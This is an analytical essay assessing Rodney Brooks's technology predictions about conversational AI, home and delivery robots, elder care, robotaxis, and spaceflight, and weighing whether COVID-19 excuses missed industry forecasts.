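In January 2024 Brooks considered half of this done. People could now talk to ChatGPT aloud, and it did not fall into obvious patterns, but its only memory was the text of the current conversation. Two years later he judged that he had been too optimistic. He wrote that LLMs would need some form of episodic memory, and probably continuous updating, before they could be used to make an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations".

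This may be too harsh. OpenAI began adding a memory to ChatGPT in 2024, and in 2025 extended it to draw on a user's past conversations. The memory is patchy and works by feeding old material into the current text, but it does carry context from one conversation to the next. The 2018 wording does not mention emotions or continuous updating, so on a plain reading Brooks could have claimed that deployed systems arrived in the year he named.

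The arrival of ChatGPT also supported a prediction Brooks had made more in hope than expectation, that the press and researchers would not outgrow the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, before 2022. In a January 2023 post telling everyone to calm down, he noted that the test was missing from the "breathless" coverage of ChatGPT, whose performance had gone "way past the old comparisons".

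### What counts as a robot demonstration

None of the robotics predictions fell due in 2020, and Brooks did not comment on any of them in the 2021 table. The main ones, with his latest verdicts, are:

| Prediction | Dates | Brooks's view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open; very slow progress |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demo NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No demo yet; product dates "in real danger" |
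| Robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | NET 2028 | Correct, graded 18 months early |
| Robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demo NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | No demo yet; deployment date correct, graded 18 months early |

Brooks explained in the comments what he would accept as a lab demo. A reader asked about a 2019 video from Ford and Agility Robotics in which a two-legged robot climbs out of a van and carries a package to a front step. Brooks answered that this was a concept video from a public relations department, and no more a demonstration than an episode of Star Trek is a demonstration of warp drive. He thought such films could still be valuable. Apple's 1987 film of a talking assistant guided researchers for years, but Siri did not come out until 2010, and in 2021 it still could not do many of the things in the film.

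He wrote that a real demonstration shows an autonomous system solving the hard problems, and he listed six for this case. The van has to park in a suitable place. The robot has to get out without losing its balance, and either the van or the robot has to choose a spot where the resident will notice the package. The robot must then plan a path, follow it while coping with dogs and people, and, if it falls, get up and collect what it dropped. He thought only the path planning might be within reach in 2021. People who had seen Agility's robots up close, operating under remote control, knew that they fell hard and needed a crane to get back up.

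This list is stricter than the 2018 wording, in which the task starts at the vehicle, so the vehicle does not have to park itself. But Brooks published the list four years before the date for the demo, and any such robot can be judged against it. His exclusion of small four-legged robots from the home prediction is harder to defend because he announced it in January 2026, when the date for that demo had already arrived.

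### Delivery, elder care and the home

In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that nobody had plausibly demonstrated the last ten yards of delivery. He does not count the food delivery robots that run on pavements, because each trip needs someone to load the robot, a customer to unload it and a remote operator in case of trouble. When a reader told him in 2023 that such robots were working in several European cities, Brooks replied that everyone he had talked to with access to them said they were largely under remote control. This evidence is second-hand, but the prediction does not depend on it, because the robots wait outside for the customer instead of putting the delivery inside the front door.

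Brooks wrote that no robot had reliably demonstrated even one of the elder care tasks he named, such as getting a person out of bed or helping them use the toilet. Six months earlier he had mentioned demonstrations of single tasks in a few laboratories, so his objection must be that these do not work "again and again". Elder care is difficult for robots because a carer has to hold people up. Walking robots keep their balance by pumping in energy quickly, which makes a heavy one dangerous when it falls. Manufacturers have built lighter robots in response, but these are too weak to support an adult. Brooks does not think more training data will solve this, because today's robots also lack the necessary sensing and control of force. He blames research funders for neglecting the problem, and says he was far too optimistic about them in 2018.

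Hands are a related obstacle. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that suction grippers have become much better at picking goods from jumbled piles, but hands with fingers have improved very slowly. (He disclosed in 2023 that he advises Ambi Robotics, which makes robots with suction grippers.) He now predicts that the dexterity of deployable robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. If he is right, less than four years would remain to fulfill his hope that dexterous hands will be generally available by 2040.

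Home robots have made more progress than his verdict suggests. In 2022 Brooks was impressed by Amazon's Astro, a wheeled robot that could map an unfamiliar house within minutes, and he later praised the navigation of Matic's robot vacuum cleaner. Neither can handle a step. In mid-2026 Brooks dismissed the humanoid robots in company videos as "theater", performed on film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around. In April 2025, however, the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in real homes that were not in their training data. They also ran on wheels, so they did not meet his condition about steps either.

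Some heads of humanoid robot companies share Brooks's doubts. He cites a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which they tried to lower expectations. Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s. The executives' caution is more credible because they had a financial interest in saying the opposite, although Brooks chose the quotations.

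Brooks's fear for the product dates follows from a rule he stated in January 2025, that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after its lab demos before it works 99.9% of the time at low cost. In 2018 he had allowed only four years from the first demonstration of a home robot to an expensive product, and nine years from that demonstration to an affordable one. Even if a lab had met his conditions on the first day of 2026, under his rule a cheap and reliable home robot would arrive in 2036 at the earliest.

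## How COVID-19 affected deployments, and whether it excuses missed forecasts

Brooks devoted one paragraph of the 2021 scorecard to whether COVID-19 excused missed forecasts. He did not try to measure how much the pandemic had delayed any car, robot or rocket. He expected some people to say that other forecasters' misses in 2020 should not count because something unforeseen had happened. "No, I will not let you play that game," he answered. He argued that forecasts turn out too optimistic because forecasters underestimate the uncertainties in bringing a technology into use. In his view, anyone who accepts COVID-19 as an excuse must also accept that the engineering was harder than expected, or that customers did not like the product. He wrote that his own predictions were about the unexpected having a bigger effect than other people allow for, and that the pandemic was another example.

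This is a good argument about whether a forecast failed, but it does not explain why it failed. Someone who promised driverless taxis by 2020 was wrong whatever the cause. But if the pandemic delayed cars that were otherwise ready, the missed date is weak evidence of how hard self-driving is. The cause matters to anyone deciding which forecasters to trust about the next decade, because engineering problems are more common than pandemics.

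### Delays, lost funding and new demand

Waymo shut down in two steps. In mid-March 2020 it paused its Phoenix rides with safety drivers and its tests in California. It kept its fully driverless rides running because it considered them compatible with social distancing, according to Engadget's *Waymo goes dark except for fully driverless rides* (2020). Within two weeks it had suspended those too, along with local delivery and truck testing, according to Automotive Fleet's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Operations* (2020). Waymo's *Resuming our driving operations in Phoenix* (2020) gives 11 May as the test fleet's return date, with passengers to follow later.

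When Waymo opened its driverless rides to the public on 8 October, the pandemic was limiting the size of the service but had raised the share of rides that were driverless. That share had been 5–10% earlier in the year. It was now 100%, because Waymo was still fitting barriers between the front and back seats before it let employees ride with passengers again. Waymo (2020) expected the rides with an employee on board to add capacity and cover a larger area once they resumed. The pandemic had no bearing on Brooks's objection that people were still overseeing the cars remotely.

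Ford announced a longer delay in April 2020, postponing its self-driving service, planned for Miami, Washington and Austin, from 2021 to 2022. It said it needed time to learn how the pandemic had changed people's attitudes to shared vehicles. Distancing rules also prevented tests with two people in the front seats, according to GearBrain's *Ford delays driverless car services to 2022 due to Covid-19*. Axios reported in *Ford's big year upended by coronavirus* (2020) that Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, told analysts he had never had a business plan "called 'pandemic'".

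The project failed despite the extra year. Argo AI, which was developing Ford's driving software, began carrying passengers in Miami in December 2021, but with safety drivers. It shut down in October 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen withdrew their support, and it never offered the public a ride without a safety driver.

Some companies also lost funding or had to cut costs. Cruise laid off about 150 people, or 8% of its staff, in May 2020, though it still had billions of dollars in the bank. Most of them worked outside engineering, according to Transport Topics' *GM's Self-Driving Unit Cruise to Lay Off Almost 8% of Staff*, but Autoblog (2020) reports that the cuts included a team working on lidar, a sensor that uses laser pulses. Starsky Robotics, which was automating long-haul trucks, ran out of money and closed in mid-March, just as US lockdowns were beginning. Its chief executive partly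 blamed "exponential increases" in the cost of improving its AI, according to Fortune (2020). Some investment continued that year. Waymo raised $2.25 billion, and Amazon bought Zoox, another self-driving company that had cut staff.

The pandemic increased demand for other robots. In April 2020 California allowed Nuro to test its small delivery vehicles, which have no room for a person, on public roads. That spring Nuro also used them to carry supplies at two temporary hospitals, and in December the state issued its first permit for a commercial driverless service to Nuro. Hospitals bought wheeled robots that disinfect rooms with ultraviolet light, and the European Commission announced that it would buy 200 of them. The pandemic sped up sales of these disinfection robots but not their invention, since manufacturers were already selling them before 2020.

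Brooks mentioned Nuro only once in the 2021 scorecard, as the one company that said it had tested driverless vehicles in California without a chase car. He did not connect it with his prediction that driverless package delivery in a restricted part of a major US city would come no earlier than 2023. A year later he wrote that no driverless vehicles were delivering packages anywhere, apart from some food robots on campuses. But Nuro had begun delivering pizzas by driverless vehicle in one part of Houston in April 2021. If a pizza counts as a package, Brooks's delivery prediction was arguably too pessimistic by almost two years. He could reply that the Houston service was a trial, and that in 2018 he had said he meant viable businesses.

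### What Uber paid Aurora

Brooks's most striking example of the industry's troubles in 2020 was Uber. He wrote that it had sold its self-driving division for "minus $ 400 million", and joked that he might have taken it for minus $350 million. He left out what Uber got in return. Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), a filing with the US securities regulator, describes the $400 million as a cash investment in Aurora, the self-driving start-up acquiring the division. In exchange for the division and the cash, Uber expected to own about 26% of Aurora, or about 40% together with the division's other investors and its employees. The deal valued Aurora at $10 billion, according to *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020), so Uber's stake was worth about $2.6 billion on paper.

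Brooks was right that the division had lost much of its value. Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020) reports that the sale valued it at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion the year before. Aurora's shares also proved a risky form of payment. Uber's *SEC Form 3* (2021) shows that it held 300.9 million of them when Aurora went public in November 2021. They were worth more than $3 billion at the end of that year but about $360 million at the end of 2022, less than the cash Uber had invested.

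The pandemic had cut deeply into Uber's revenue, which made its self-driving division harder to keep. But the division was spending about $500 million a year, and Chapman and Hull describe earlier problems: a lawsuit from Waymo, a test car that killed a pedestrian, and a growing recognition across the industry that self-driving would take much more time and money than expected. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said in April 2020 that he did not expect the pandemic to delay the company's progress in the long term. Tech Brew (2020) reports that he was relying on simulation and virtual testing.

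### The forecasts that had already failed

The best evidence for Brooks's refusal to excuse anyone comes from before the pandemic. In March 2017 he copied 21 industry forecasts about driverless cars from a website for a slide in his talks. By January 2021 the dates of 12 had passed, and none of those had come true. He was confident that the three for 2021 would fail too, and the other six were for 2024 or later. In January 2022 he counted 17 misses on a list that had grown to 23. One of the misses was a forecast that Audi would have fully autonomous cars by 2017.

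Some of the twelve forecasts may have been for 2020, so the virus could have affected them. But none of the forecasts had come true when Brooks reviewed the same list on 1 January 2020, and companies were already postponing dates that were years away. In 2014 the head of Daimler gave 2025 as a possible date for full autonomy. In November 2019 his successor announced a "reality check" and questioned whether self-driving cars would make money.

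Cruise had also missed its date before the pandemic. It had hoped to launch a taxi service in San Francisco by the end of 2019, but gave up that target in July because the cars needed more testing (White, 2019, *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019*). It had not set a new date when the pandemic began. General Motors stopped funding the business in 2024, citing growing competition and the time and expense of expanding (Fortune, 2024).

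The known pandemic delays are also too short to explain the misses. Waymo's test cars were off the roads around Phoenix for less than two months, and Ford postponed its launch by a year. The forecast for Audi was already more than two years overdue when the pandemic began.

However, 2020 provides little support for Brooks's own predictions about cars. Any delay helps a NET prediction, so he would have scored just as well if the virus had shut down the whole industry for a year. He attributed the slow progress to unusual situations on the road, and even to "some pretty common aspects of normal driving". The delays of 2019, when companies admitted their cars weren't ready, support that explanation much better than anything during the pandemic.

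### A million robotaxis

The pandemic is a particularly poor excuse for Tesla. On 23 April 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would have "one million robo-taxis" on the road in 2020, with fares well below those of Uber and Lyft. Brooks and the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed on Twitter to eat all the Tesla robotaxis on the road at the end of 2020. Tesla had none on the road then or a year later.

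Musk's plan relied on new software to turn Teslas that customers already owned into taxis. The software could not drive the cars without supervision. A shortage of cars was not the main obstacle, since Tesla delivered almost 500,000 in 2020. Musk still predicted in July that Tesla would reach level 5 autonomy (a car that can drive itself anywhere, in any conditions a human could manage) by the end of 2020, and in December that it would reach full autonomy in 2021. When a reader argued that Musk was merely overoptimistic and did not need hype to raise money, Brooks replied that Musk was still responsible for what he said.

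Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. In January 2026 Brooks called this a "facade" and wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. In mid-2026 he still refused to count it because a human either sat in each car or followed it in another.

In August 2026 Tesla's Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervisors in the cars (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and more than a million by early September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December it announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo. Tesla did not make clear whether its total included supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous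 Miles*).

Tesla's robotaxi fleet is still small. By late November Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, its two-seat taxis without pedals or a steering wheel, in Texas, but riders had spotted only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). In October it had just 34 cars for its Houston service area (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*). Even if every registered Cybercab were carrying passengers, the fleet would be about 0.1% of the million robotaxis Musk promised for 2020. But Brooks's claim that Tesla was not on a path to a real service now looks too harsh.

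### Rockets in the same year

SpaceX kept to Brooks's timetable despite the pandemic. It carried two NASA astronauts to the International Space Station in May 2020 and four more people in November. The company's own schedule had slipped in 2019, when a capsule exploded in a ground test and engineers had to fix a faulty valve.

Boeing, which was building a second capsule for NASA, had worse technical problems. Software errors put the capsule in the wrong orbit during an uncrewed test flight in December 2019, and more software trouble delayed the repeat flight into 2021. Brooks had predicted that two companies would have launched people by 2022. Boeing did not launch people until June 2024, so his prediction was about a year and a half too optimistic.

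Paid suborbital flights slipped too, and Virgin Galactic's delays allow a rough comparison between the effects of the virus and of a technical fault. The company postponed a crewed test flight in November 2020 because New Mexico had tightened its COVID-19 restrictions. It tried again on 12 December, but the rocket motor failed to ignite, and it did not reach space until the following May. The restrictions delayed it by about three weeks and the fault by more than five months. By Brooks's count, customers paid for about six suborbital seats in 2021, all with Blue Origin, which was still short of the "few handfuls" in his prediction.

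Spaceflight suggests that the state of the technology mattered more than the virus. The comparison is imperfect because astronauts routinely quarantine before a launch, while taxi companies had to persuade strangers to share cars.

Brooks later applied his rule to his own prediction that suborbital tourist flights would be running more than once a week by 2026. In January 2026 Blue Origin paused its flights for two years to concentrate on the Moon, after NASA's new administrator had welcomed its competition with SpaceX to land astronauts there. Brooks described this as an external change but still wrote that he had been too optimistic.

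Brooks added that external events usually delay the deployment of new technologies, but if they are bad enough they "sometimes speed it up". His example appears to be war, mistyped as "a way". COVID-19 is another example. No regulator had authorized an mRNA vaccine for people before 2020, and two were in use by the end of that year. If Brooks had made a cautious NET prediction about them in 2018, it might have turned out to be too pessimistic.
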